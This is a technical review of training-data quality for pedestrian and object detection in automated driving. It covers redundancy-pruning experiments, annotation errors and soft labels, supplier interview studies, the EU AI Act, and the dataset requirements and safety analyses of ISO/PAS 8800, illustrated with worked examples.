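In the paper's notation, the value of a frame is ψ[k] = V(θ̂[k−1], θ\*, z[k]), where θ̂[k−1] is the estimate before the frame arrives, θ\* is the target, and z[k] describes the frame's features. Reis and colleagues call this a closed loop because each decision affects the next. A fixed rule such as "record whenever the wipers are on" would keep recording rainy frames after the dataset had enough of them. Many anomaly detectors have the same weakness because they compare new frames with a model of past data that doesn't change while the car is driving.

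If the carmaker in the example keeps its 62,000 fine-day frames and wants them to make up 40% of the dataset, it needs 155,000 frames in total. The car would have to collect another 19,000 fine-night, 21,000 rainy-day and 15,000 rainy-night frames, and could discard any further fine-day frames. Taking all 15,000 rainy-night frames from one long drive would satisfy these quotas, so the target also has to require diversity or limit similarity.

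The paper presents a concept without experiments and leaves the choice of metrics to future work. Selective recording also has two disadvantages that a carmaker would need to address. If the operational design domain changes, the carmaker cannot recover the discarded frames. The recorded frames also no longer reflect how often each condition occurs on the road, which is useful information for setting the target shares, so the car should at least keep counts of what it discards.

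### A framework organised by driving task

The characteristics that matter also depend on what the data is for. Zhou, Chen and Sha (2025), in *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving*, connect data quality to driving through five layers: data, data quality, task, application and goal. For instance, data on buildings beside a motorway is redundant for driving along it, but a car may need that data to find its position or park.

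The framework lists seven quality dimensions: completeness, consistency, correctness, noise level, redundancy, relevance and timeliness. Engineers choose the dimensions that matter for a task, select data accordingly, train a model and check its performance. If detection gets worse after they remove redundant data, they relax the threshold and try again. This procedure connects a data measure to its effect on the detector, which an A/B ratio alone doesn't do. But the list omits representativeness and balance, so a team relying on it could optimise the dataset for the wrong mix of conditions.

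Zhou and colleagues tried the framework on redundancy in nuScenes-mini, a sample of a public driving dataset with 10 scenes and 404 frames. Six cameras face different directions, and neighbouring views overlap by 15 or 20 degrees, so two cameras often capture the same object. Removing some of the duplicate labels left the detector's performance about the same or improved it. Ten scenes are too few to establish that this holds across weather, cities and times of day, and Zhou and colleagues call for tests on larger and more varied datasets.

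### Redundant labels in overlapping camera views

In a follow-up, *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026) repeated the camera experiment on Argoverse 2, a larger public dataset. The method gives every labelled box a completeness score, the area of the box inside the image divided by its full area. If the scores of two views of the same object differ by more than a threshold, only the more complete box stays in the training set.

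Suppose the front camera shows 40% of a pedestrian's box and the front-right camera shows all of it. The scores are 0.4 and 1.0, a difference of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 drops the front camera's label, while a threshold of 0.8 keeps both labels, so a higher threshold keeps more redundancy.

The experiments used the object detector YOLOv8 and measured its performance by mAP50. This score summarises precision and recall across all classes, counting a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the labelled box (intersection over union) is at least 0.5. On nuScenes-mini, pruning raised mAP50 for three pairs of cameras, from 0.66 to 0.70, from 0.64 to 0.67 and from 0.53 to 0.55. For the other three pairs, the score stayed at its baseline.

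On Argoverse 2, every pruned training set gave a slightly worse detector:

| Threshold | Labels removed, of 187,265 | Recall | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0 | 0.565 | 0.640 |
| 0.6 | 7,651 | 0.554 | 0.630 |
| 0.5 | 9,442 | 0.557 | 0.622 |
| 0.4 | 11,018 | 0.545 | 0.618 |
| 0.3 | 12,810 | 0.538 | 0.617 |
| 0.2 | 14,345 | 0.544 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 | 16,056 | 0.531 | 0.604 |

Pruning removes 4.1% to 8.6% of the labels and, as Zhou and colleagues emphasise, performance stays close to the baseline. However, mAP50 falls steadily as pruning increases, which suggests that the removed labels were not entirely redundant. Recall also falls, by up to 3.4 percentage points, so the detector misses more objects. If the images themselves stay in the set, a possible reason is that pruning leaves pedestrians unlabelled and so teaches the detector to ignore people at the edge of the picture.

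The results don't include the spread across repeated training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance, particularly the gains of only 0.02 to 0.04 on nuScenes-mini, a very small dataset. The larger experiment is the better guide for a safety-critical detector, and it gives no reason to expect pruning to improve detection.

The study also measured redundancy between cameras and lidar on nuScenes. Its redundancy ratio is the share of objects detected by the combined system that lidar also detects alone. If the combined system finds 20 objects and lidar alone finds 15 of them, the ratio is 0.75. Redundancy was highest close to the car, and removing nearby lidar data had little effect on detection at a suitable distance threshold. Removing that data may save computing time, but a car has the least time to avoid nearby pedestrians, and if dirt covers the camera, only the lidar can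 detect them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that driving systems need some redundancy for safety. A measure of training data quality should not be used to decide how much redundancy a car keeps on the road.

### European adoption and the EU AI Act

CEN approved ISO/IEC 5259-2 as a European standard on 18 May 2025. According to the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), national bodies had until November 2025 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. Adoption doesn't oblige carmakers to use the standard. Natale distinguishes such voluntary standards from the harmonised standards that European bodies are developing to support the EU AI Act.

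Article 10 of the Act covers many of the same topics. Jung and colleagues summarise it as requiring that the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. A pedestrian detector for emergency braking looks like an obvious example of a high-risk system.

However, Article 10 does not apply directly to AI safety components in cars that need type approval, the official certification of a vehicle model before sale. Article 2(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes high-risk systems covered by the EU's vehicle regulations from most of its provisions, including those on data. Articles 107 and 109 instead amend those regulations to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts further vehicle rules on AI safety components. Type-approval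 law could therefore still require carmakers to use representative training data.

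## Data quality requirements at driver-assistance suppliers

The data quality standards leave each company to choose its own characteristics, measures and thresholds. A driver-assistance supplier must turn these choices into requirements that a data supplier can meet and a buyer can check. Researchers, most of them in Gothenburg, have interviewed people in the industry about how they do this. The interviewees said the process depends heavily on contracts and written labelling rules, and many struggled to connect the quality of a dataset with the quality of the finished driving function.

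### A framework from a Swedish supplier

For *Identifying and managing data quality requirements* (2023), Pradhan, Heyn and Knauss worked with a large Swedish company that sells driver-assistance hardware and software directly to carmakers. They interviewed eight experts, five from the company and three from partner organisations, and combined the answers with a literature review. They then checked the results in two surveys, with six and four respondents, and in a focus group of five.

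The study produced 27 data quality challenges, 82 attributes (roughly what ISO calls characteristics), 30 metrics and 13 candidate solutions. A challenge is a concrete problem, such as a wrong label or a badly calibrated sensor. Pradhan and colleagues sort the challenges into five groups, which concern the availability, management, source and structure of data and the trust people can place in it. Their workflow has six steps:

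1. Identify the challenges from interviews, surveys and publications.
2. Collect relevant attributes, and merge those that differ only in wording.
3. Link each challenge to the attributes it affects.
4. Define metrics for the attributes.
5. Find solutions for the challenges.
6. Present the results to managers, colleagues or customers.

A team can do most of these steps in parallel and repeat them as it learns more. Unlike ISO/IEC 25012, which starts from a fixed list of characteristics, the workflow starts from problems people have encountered. This makes it easier to see why an attribute matters, but the workflow will miss problems that nobody has encountered or read about.

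The list of attributes needs more work. For example, "unambiguous" has its own entry and also appears in an entry on clarity. Forty-nine attributes have no metric, including precision, traceability and credibility, all three of which are among ISO's fifteen characteristics. Pradhan and colleagues say these attributes have no tangible numeric value, which is hard to accept for precision.

### From dropped frames to completeness

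One interviewee reported that recordings sometimes lose frames. In the interviewee's example, losing three frames from a 30-second clip leaves out 0.7 seconds, which makes it harder to track objects. A car at 50 km/h covers nearly 10 metres in that time. Pradhan and colleagues call this kind of loss data drop and distinguish it from incomplete data, where a record arrives whole but lacks some crucial information.

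They link data drop to completeness, among other attributes. A simple metric would divide the number of frames stored by the number the camera recorded. If three frames account for 0.7 seconds, the full clip has about 129 frames, and its completeness is 126/129, or 0.98. The denominator has to come from the camera, because the stored clip may contain no trace of the missing frames. The framework's timeliness metric, by contrast, divides the records that arrive within an acceptable time by all records that arrive, so a clip that lost half its frames could still have a perfect score.

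The camera could number its frames so that software can find the gaps, and the team could then recover the missing frames or exclude the clip. This would resemble the study's solution for delayed data, in which software compares departure and arrival times and notifies the people responsible if the difference is too large. The team would then recalculate completeness to check that the fix worked. It should also look at where the gaps are, because three missing frames in a row could hide the moment when a child steps off the kerb, whereas three scattered frames are a minor loss.

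### Rankings from ten respondents

Too little labelled data ranked first in the first survey, with a score of 4.33, and tied with incorrect labelling in the second, at 3.75. To calculate these scores, Pradhan and colleagues asked respondents to rank the challenges within each group and to rate the severity of the group from 1 to 6. They multiplied each challenge's rank value by the group's rating, averaged over the respondents and divided by the number of challenges in the group. Scores from different groups are hard to compare because last place is worth a third of the group's rating in a group of three but only a tenth in a group of ten.

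The rankings also changed a lot between the surveys. Incorrect labelling rose from eighth place to joint first, while the dependence of data on external conditions fell from fourth to eighteenth. A lack of variety in test environments, which is close to a lack of representativeness, ranked near the top in both. With so few respondents, only large and repeated differences are meaningful.

The focus group assessed 107 proposed links between challenges and attributes and rejected four as invalid. That makes the links look better supported than they are:

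| Focus group's view of the link | Links |
|---|---|
| All experts accepted it | 30 |
| A majority accepted it | 45 |
| Evenly split | 2 |
| A majority doubted it | 26 |
| Rejected as invalid | 4 |

Only 75 of the links (70%) had majority support. Most participants worked in automated driving. Nobody has yet applied the framework in a real project. It is a reasonable checklist for a first discussion with a supplier, but there is no evidence that it leads to better data or a better detector.

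### Buying data without a complete specification

The difficulties of buying data are clearer in a study of 19 experts from three carmakers, one supplier and one company that labels data for others. The researchers held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022 and reported them in several papers. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) covers data, annotation and business relations, and *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) covers requirements.

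Carmakers traditionally write a specification, ask several suppliers for offers and often choose the cheapest. This works badly for training data because the buyer doesn't know at the start which data the detector will need. A team trains on a first batch, finds the cases where the model performs poorly and looks for more examples of them. If the contract fixes the dataset in advance, each change could require new negotiations.

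The requirements that suppliers receive are often unhelpful. One interviewee's customers demanded that the system "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". Other clients specified precisely how accurate the annotations had to be, but sent recordings that made this accuracy impossible to achieve. Carmakers press their suppliers for better quality metrics, and one supplier admitted that it found them hard to devise too. These companies often had no shared measure on which to set a threshold.

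In a workshop with 25 participants, annotation consistency received the most votes of any annotation topic, though only five of 31. Correctness received four and pixel precision none. An interviewee explained that inconsistency was a much bigger problem than a box two pixels too wide, because hundreds of annotators had read the same specification differently and given the same type of object different classes from one image to the next.

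Heyn and colleagues recommend partnerships that allow both sides to revise the data specification as they learn. They also advise companies to specify the annotation process in writing, record why they selected particular data and agree on metrics for variety. The carmaker needs these records for its safety case. One interviewee said that a carmaker facing litigation would have to prove its own diligence rather than rely on the supplier's word.

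### Types and causes of annotation errors

Two 2025 papers by Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues look at annotation in more detail. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* classifies errors, and *RE for AI in Practice* examines the requirements given to annotators. Both draw on 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes. Their tables of interviewees match, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

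The first paper sorts 18 error types under three headings:

| Heading | Error types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance gaps; missing edge cases; selection bias; poorly synchronised or calibrated sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; faulty bounding box; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; errors from human or automation bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators unaware of the purpose; poor hand-offs; too little review and logging; no common standards; labels that do not align across sensors |

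Many of these, such as insufficient guidance and poor hand-offs, are causes of errors rather than errors in the labels. The list therefore helps trace defects to their origin but is awkward for counting them. Four industry experts who reviewed it found it useful for tracing, and one compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers use.

Saeeda and colleagues started with 64 codes and removed those with three mentions or fewer, but how often people mention an error is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The final list also has no separate entry for an object without a box, although this is the most common error researchers have found when relabelling public datasets.

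The second paper groups the difficulties under edge cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency and limited resources. Several examples concern money and time. One team cut its manual checks from 10% to 5% of the data and then found wrong classes in the unchecked part. Another interviewee estimated that correcting errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as proper labelling would have. Instructions can also lose detail as they pass from the carmaker through its suppliers to the annotators, who may not know what the labels are for.

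### Why labels are uncertain

Some images contain too little information for annotators to label them with certainty, even with more money and clearer instructions. A distant pedestrian may cover only a few pixels, and a parked van may hide everything except a person's head and one arm. In the second case, annotators must also decide whether to draw the box around the visible part or the whole person.

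*MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) measured how object size affects labelling agreement on street images from Gothenburg. Three annotators independently labelled 258 images. Their chance-corrected agreement on object classes was 0.963 for large objects but 0.783 for small ones. Small objects make up 67% of the dataset, so the average quality of its labels depends mostly on the objects annotators agree on least.

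Class boundaries are another source of doubt. Rasch and Pai count a person riding a bicycle as one object, a cyclist, even when the rider is waiting at a traffic light, but they count a person pushing a bicycle as two, a pedestrian and a bicycle. Another team could reasonably draw these boundaries differently. Interviewees in the 2025 studies were unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, or whether to label someone on a scooter as a relevant pedestrian.

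Longer instructions don't necessarily help. One expert complained about 140-page guidelines, and another pointed out that guidelines can't be concise and also cover every case.

Rules also change during a project. Suppose annotators draw the first 150,000 boxes of the example dataset under a rule that makes a person pushing a bicycle a cyclist, and the other 100,000 under a rule that makes the same person a pedestrian. If 1% of the boxes show such a person, the first batch contains 1,500 labels that are wrong under the new rule. A reviewer who checks each batch against its own rule will find no errors, but the detector is trained on both batches and therefore on contradictory labels.

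### Eleven answers and one label

Many datasets store a single class for each object, even if several people labelled it. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of traffic-camera images, combines the work of three to nine annotators by averaging their boxes and taking the most common class. With five annotators, 98.2% of the labels already matched the final consensus. However, the consensus had a false negative rate of 15.7% when compared with expert labels. A stable consensus can therefore still be wrong, especially if most annotators overlook the same objects.

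In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four public datasets, including the driving datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. They asked at least eleven annotators to classify each object and stored the answers as a soft label, which records disagreement by giving each class its share of the votes. If six people call an object a pedestrian and five call it a cyclist, the soft label is about 0.55 for pedestrian and 0.45 for cyclist. A majority vote would store only "pedestrian", as if all eleven had agreed.

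The number of errors found in KITTI depends heavily on how much agreement between annotators is required. Penquitt and colleagues found 22,710 missing boxes, equal to 57.4% of the original number, when they counted every object that at least half the annotators recognised. When they required 80% agreement and a height of at least 40 pixels, they found only 961, or 2.4%. Some of the 22,710 boxes are in regions that KITTI's creators deliberately marked as "don't care", so not all of them should be counted as mistakes. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports that correcting 97 KITTI images by hand raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955, even after the removal of 41 doubtful or wrong ones.

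The choice of labels can also change which detector scores highest. On KITTI's original labels, YOLOv8-L had an average precision (a score that combines precision and recall) of 74.7%, and Grounding DINO, a more general model, had 29.2%. On the new labels, YOLOv8-L fell to 26.7% and Grounding DINO rose to 39.4%. Penquitt and colleagues describe rankings as largely stable across their datasets, but these two detectors switched places on KITTI. A likely reason is that YOLOv8-L had learned KITTI's labelling conventions as well as the appearance of cars and people.

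Soft labels would make the example detector's miss rate more informative. Suppose that each of 24,000 of the 25,000 test pedestrians was recognised by at least 80% of annotators, and that the detector misses 400 of these pedestrians and 300 of the other 1,000. Its miss rate is 1.7% for the clear cases and 30% for the doubtful ones, compared with 2.8% overall. Leaving out the doubtful cases would make the detector look much better, but they probably include many distant and half-hidden people whom a car should detect early. Reporting both rates would be more honest.

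A soft label doesn't show why annotators disagreed. Asking more annotators won't settle the question if the image is too blurred, but rewriting the labelling rule might if the rule is unclear. Penquitt and colleagues' labels also cover only uncertainty about the class, not about where the edges of the bounding box belong.

### Written rules, versions and review

The practitioners in the 2025 studies mostly recommend treating annotation rules as a product that needs testing and maintenance. A team should try new rules on a small sample, see where annotators disagree and revise the rules before labelling the full dataset. Each batch of labels should carry the version number of its rules. In the bicycle example, the version number would let engineers find the 150,000 boxes to recheck. Interviewees also suggested explaining the purpose of the labels to annotators, referring unclear cases to experts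 and paying bonuses for quality so that people don't rush difficult images.

These recommendations are plausible, but Saeeda and colleagues collected them as opinions and did not test whether they reduce errors. Some also conflict with the budget limits the same interviewees described. Having eleven people classify every object, as Penquitt and colleagues did, would be expensive for a dataset with 250,000 boxes. A company could use multiple annotators only for the test set and a sample of small or partly hidden pedestrians.

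Automation can reduce the work, but interviewees warned that annotators may accept a tool's suggestions without checking them. Software also has trouble finding existing errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) reported that even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels. In the 2026 study, the most effective method was to review unmatched detections in order of the detector's confidence. At its best setting on KITTI, it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its suggestions were correct.

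### From data quality to the driving function

The researchers showed the 19 experts a diagram that led from data quality through annotation preciseness, model accuracy and perception correctness to the quality of the function. The experts could often estimate how accurate the system had to be for a given function, but found it much harder to derive requirements for the data and annotations. One said that image quality is hard to quantify even before machine learning is involved, and that its effect on model performance is "not at all linear". Another warned that a slight fault in one place can degrade the entire system.

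Responsibility for these steps is also divided. The annotation company knows how its staff drew the bounding boxes, the supplier knows how the detector used them, and the carmaker knows when the car must brake. ISO/IEC 25012 includes traceability, but a log of who drew a box isn't enough to determine how an error in that box affects braking.

*Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, a longer account of the same interviews by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, reports that practitioners assess quality by running systems through catalogues of scenarios and tracking key indicators. If the car brakes too late in a scenario, the cause could be a missing label, a weak model or an unlucky interaction between software modules. To separate the effect of correcting the labels from that of retraining, a team could train the same detector several times on the original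 labels and several times on corrected ones, then run every version through the same braking scenarios.

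## ISO/PAS 8800: dataset properties tied to vehicle safety

Experts at carmakers and suppliers could often estimate how accurate a driving function had to be, but struggled to turn that estimate into requirements for data and labels. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives them a procedure for doing this, in which they start from a hazard to people and work down to the dataset. Engineers using ISO/IEC 25012 and ISO/IEC 5259-2 start from the data and have to find acceptable values elsewhere.

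### A supplement to two safety standards

ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to handle malfunctions of an AI system and extends concepts from ISO 21448 to handle functional insufficiencies. It adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a safety lifecycle, a method for deriving requirements, and guidance on data, testing and operation. It also applies to some systems outside ISO 21448, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance but doesn't perceive its surroundings.

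Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain that trained models come under ISO/PAS 8800, while components without an AI model stay under ISO 26262. In a pedestrian detector, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the neural network, and ISO 26262 covers the conventional code that resizes the camera images. The system they study, a learned estimator of battery charge, needs only these two standards because it has no complex sensors, but a camera-based detector also needs ISO 21448. If a model cannot meet its requirements, its developers report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can restrict the operating conditions or add another kind of sensor.

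A component may need ISO/PAS 8800 even if ISO 26262 assigns it no integrity level. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and two colleagues, all at the chipmaker Qualcomm, analyse a hands-off driving function that should work only on motorways. If perception mistakes a similar road alongside for the motorway, the driver may accept the offer to let go of the wheel, and the car may leave its lane. The researchers rate the possible injuries as severe but the situation as rare and normally controllable, so ISO 26262 assigns no integrity level. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because people could be hurt and the driver might not prevent it. If that risk is too high and a learned model contributes to it, ISO/PAS 8800 applies.

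### From a missed stop sign to a training image

ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements on products or processes, so it asks developers to build an assurance argument for each project. Hawkins (2025) works through such an argument for a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for the British standards body BSI.

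| Step | In the stop-sign case |
|---|---|
| Vehicle hazard | The car drives past a stop sign that it failed to detect |
| Safety requirement | Correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign on the car's path is within 80 metres |
| Performance requirement for the model | A mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Robustness requirement for the model | The same precision across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage |
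| Dataset requirement | Samples for every viable combination of those conditions |
| Verification | Tests on images chosen by people outside the development team |
| Evidence for the argument | Test results, dataset checks and a log of development decisions |

The 95% comes from a vehicle-level limit, set by an analysis under ISO 26262, on how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many frames show each sign and how much distance the car needs to stop. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds. At ten frames per second, the camera records the sign about 58 times, and missing three scattered frames does no harm.

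However, a detector that finds 19 of 20 signs in every frame but always misses the same one also scores 95%. The requirement therefore also needs to limit repeated misses of the same sign. Hawkins notes that the system's architect can specify how many times each sign must be detected, but the 95% requirement does not include such a number.

ISO's next step is clause 9.5.2, "Derivation of refined AI safety requirements to manage uncertainty". In Hawkins's case, the robustness requirement fits this description best. It specifies the conditions in which the detector's performance is in doubt and requires the same precision there. That addresses input quality, but not the uncertainty from a limited test. Suppose the detector finds the sign in 960 of 1,000 independent frames with heavy rain. The 95% interval for this 96% detection rate runs from 94.6% to 97.0%, so the test hasn't established that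 the true rate is at least 95%. A stricter refinement would require the lower end of the interval to be at least 95% in each condition.

Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes in one score, so two detectors can both score 0.90 although one misses more signs. Hawkins therefore requires a justification that the threshold satisfies the original safety requirements, including that the detector place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

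The dataset requirement is demanding. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, an average of about 30 images per combination, or fewer than one for each type of sign. Not every combination is viable, but there would still be too few images if half the combinations were excluded. Hawkins found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones.

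Another of Hawkins's requirements is that every sign in the images must be one used on British roads. The images come from Germany, so the team removed the signs that Britain doesn't use. This satisfies the wording of the requirement but misses its purpose, because the dataset still lacks British signs that don't appear on German roads.

The team verified robustness by adding increasing amounts of artificial haze to images. The chosen model kept its required precision up to a haze level of 0.5. The aim was to show that the detector copes with fog at least as well as a competent driver, so someone still has to establish how much real fog a level of 0.5 represents. Readers can follow such links throughout the complete published safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

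### Nine dataset properties

Engineers find further dataset requirements by checking the data against a list of safety properties. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), another Qualcomm paper, takes nine of these properties from ISO/PAS 8800. It explains completeness and independence in detail. The usual engineering meanings are a reasonable guide to the other seven.

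| Property | In a labelled driving dataset | Compared with ISO/IEC 25012 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Boxes and classes closely match the real objects | Same word, much the same meaning |
| Completeness | Labels and tags are filled in, and the data cover the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances | Same word, wider meaning |
| Correctness | Labels and files contain no errors | New word, but largely part of accuracy |
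| Independence | No information leaks between the training, tuning and test sets | New |
| Integrity | Nobody has altered or damaged the data unnoticed | New as a characteristic |
| Representativeness | The mix of conditions matches the intended driving | New |
| Temporality | The data are recent enough and the timestamps are right | New word, but close to currentness |
| Traceability | Records show where each frame came from and who changed its labels | Same word, much the same meaning |
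| Verifiability | Someone can check whether the data meet the requirements | New |

The most important change is to completeness. Under ISO/IEC 25012, a supplier could report a completeness of 0.99 for the example dataset based on its tags. Abbaspour and colleagues also call a dataset incomplete if it has no night images but the car will drive at night. A carmaker working to ISO/PAS 8800 could therefore reject the same dataset for having too few images of rainy nights, so a contract that uses the term "completeness" should specify which standard's definition applies.

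Completeness now overlaps with representativeness. Abbaspour and colleagues include too few images of close obstacles among their examples of incompleteness, although one could call a dataset incomplete only if a condition is absent and unrepresentative if the condition is too rare. The overlap does little harm as long as someone records the shortage. ISO/IEC 5259-2 has a ratio that teams can use to measure representativeness.

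The nine properties do not include consistency, although practitioners in the Gothenburg workshop voted for it more often than any other annotation topic. Developers may add properties that suit their application, and consistency is an obvious candidate when labels come from hundreds of annotators.

Abbaspour and colleagues also judged which properties nine datasets, simulators, tools and studies address. All nine explicitly address traceability and verifiability, but none explicitly addresses accuracy or representativeness. The public driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset cover accuracy and representativeness only partly or implicitly. A carmaker that starts from public data would therefore have to produce much of the evidence for these two properties itself.

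### Neighbouring frames in training and test sets

Independence means that the training, tuning and test sets share no information through their sources or collection methods. The most familiar violation comes from video, where consecutive frames are nearly identical. If one frame is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the detector is tested on practically the same scene it was trained on.

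If the example dataset were split at random, about 99% of test frames would have a direct neighbour in the training or tuning set. The test set holds 10,000 of the 100,000 frames, so the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in it is about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. At ten frames per second and 50 km/h, the car moves only 1.4 metres between neighbouring frames. The measured miss rate of 2.8% would then partly reflect how well the detector has memorised particular people on particular streets.

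Leakage can also occur between separate drives. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of models, trained on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, that map the road as the car drives. In both datasets, the training, validation and test sets overlap geographically. When the researchers separated the sets by location, performance dropped significantly. They also found that some earlier conclusions about which model designs work better may have been misleading. This is arguably worse than an inflated score, because a team could have chosen the wrong model as a result.

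Another study used image hashes to look for leakage between training and test sets in KITTI and Cirrus. Hashes can find neighbouring frames with little computation, but they are less likely to detect the same junction seen from the opposite direction a week later, so engineers should also compare locations.

The usual remedy is to assign whole drives, or whole districts, to one set. This reduces the amount of independent test data. At ten frames per second, the example dataset covers less than three hours of driving. If each drive lasted ten minutes, there would be about 17 drives, and a test set with 10% of the frames would contain fewer than two of them. The miss rate would then depend heavily on which streets those drives covered.

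If the 500 rainy-night frames come from a single drive, they must all go into the same set, so the team can either train the detector on rainy nights or test it on them. To do both, it needs to record more rainy-night drives.

How strictly training and test data should be separated depends on the operational design domain. Abbaspour and colleagues treat using data from the same city streets in both sets as a violation of independence. That is sensible for a car sold across Europe, since most of its streets will be new to the detector. For a shuttle that always drives the same route, a test on that route measures the performance its operator needs to know. Even then, the test data should come from separate drives, with different people and traffic.

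### The dataset lifecycle and its safety analyses

ISO/PAS 8800 organises work on a dataset in a V-shaped process, much as ISO 26262 does for software. Engineers specify requirements for the dataset, design it, and implement it by recording, generating and labelling the data. They then verify that it meets its requirements and validate that it suits the intended use. They continue to maintain it after release, as roads and requirements change.

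During the first three phases, engineers also analyse how defects in the data could lead to harm. Abbaspour and colleagues describe four established methods, which could find the shortage of rainy nights or its effects in different ways:

| Method | Starting point | Applied to rainy nights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | Guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" | "Less", applied to night frames, leads someone to count the rainy ones | Relies on expert judgement |
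| Fault tree analysis | A hazard, traced back to its causes | A collision at night leads back to a missed pedestrian and then to scarce training examples | Someone must name the hazard first |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | A single defect, followed to its effects | An annotator overlooks a dark figure, and the detector learns to treat such figures as background | Can miss defects that act together |
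| System-theoretic process analysis | Unsafe control actions | The car does not brake because the weather differs from the training data | Produces many scenarios to prioritise |

Unlike the ratios in ISO/IEC 25012, these analyses provide a reason from outside the dataset for what it should contain. The finding that rainy nights are scarce can become a dataset requirement, such as at least 2,800 pedestrians on rainy nights from at least 20 drives. ISO requires engineers to keep a trace from each dataset requirement to the AI safety requirement it supports. If someone later proposes to drop the 20 drives to save money, the trace shows which safety requirement would lose its support.

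The Qualcomm paper's worked example is semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. One requirement is that the training and validation sets contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. The test cases divide possible datasets into groups that should pass or fail. A dataset with 11,000 annotated images passes, and one with 9,000 fails. A dataset with 11,000 images, of which only 9,500 are annotated, also fails because 1,500 images missed the annotation step.

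Abbaspour and colleagues ask reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain, but the test cases check only the number of images and their annotations. A dataset of 10,000 annotated images of sunny streets would therefore pass the tests. Only the reviewers judge whether the dataset is adequate, which matters most for avoiding missed pedestrians.

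Another requirement allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden in the annotated samples. Its test cases check that 69.9% and 70.0% pass and 70.1% fails. This is a good test of the script that enforces the limit, but weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because people who estimate how much of a body is behind a parked van will surely disagree by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A child who is 80% hidden behind a van is still on the road, but the limit excludes such children from the dataset, which therefore provides no evidence of how the detector handles them. The carmaker would need to cover this case in another way, perhaps by making the car slow down near parked vehicles.

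The case ends with error guessing, in which experts use their experience to suggest likely failures, here that the model may mistake shadows for obstacles. The team generates hazardous shadow scenes in a simulator and adds them to the test data. Abbaspour and colleagues regard the results as objective evidence that the system is safe in extreme conditions. That goes too far unless someone has shown that the model responds to simulated shadows as it does to real ones. Skoglund and colleagues make this a condition for using synthetic data. Developers must validate the whole process that generates the data, then correlate the data with real data. The case also moves from shadows mistaken for obstacles to pedestrians hidden by harsh lighting. These errors need separate tests because the first leads to sudden braking and the second to a missed person.

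### The 2018 proposal to quantify dataset uncertainty

Six years before ISO/PAS 8800, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, checked every software development requirement in ISO 26262 to see which still work for machine learning. They calculated what share of its recommended methods remain usable, counting highly recommended methods twice. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. With a specification but a model that people can't interpret, nearly all testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A pedestrian detector usually lacks a specification and uses a model that people can't interpret.

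Under the new requirements proposed to fill these gaps, a team must verify its dataset against written dataset requirements and cover higher-risk inputs better than others, so that the error rate is lowest where errors are most dangerous. One requirement goes further than any of the nine properties: "The uncertainty in the data set shall be analyzed and quantified." It covers aleatoric uncertainty, such as the effects of sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty, such as differences between the training and test distributions.

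Salay and Czarnecki divide the missing knowledge into known and unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are examples outside the dataset that are similar enough to familiar ones for software to derive their labels. For instance, adding snow to an image of a labelled pedestrian doesn't change the label. Engineers can generate many such examples. Everything else is an unknown unknown, for which the options are weaker. A team can simulate rare events, or run two automated driving systems in one car and collect the situations in which they disagree. It can also argue that safety-relevant cases are very unlikely to be among the unknown unknowns, and add a monitor that detects novel situations on the road.

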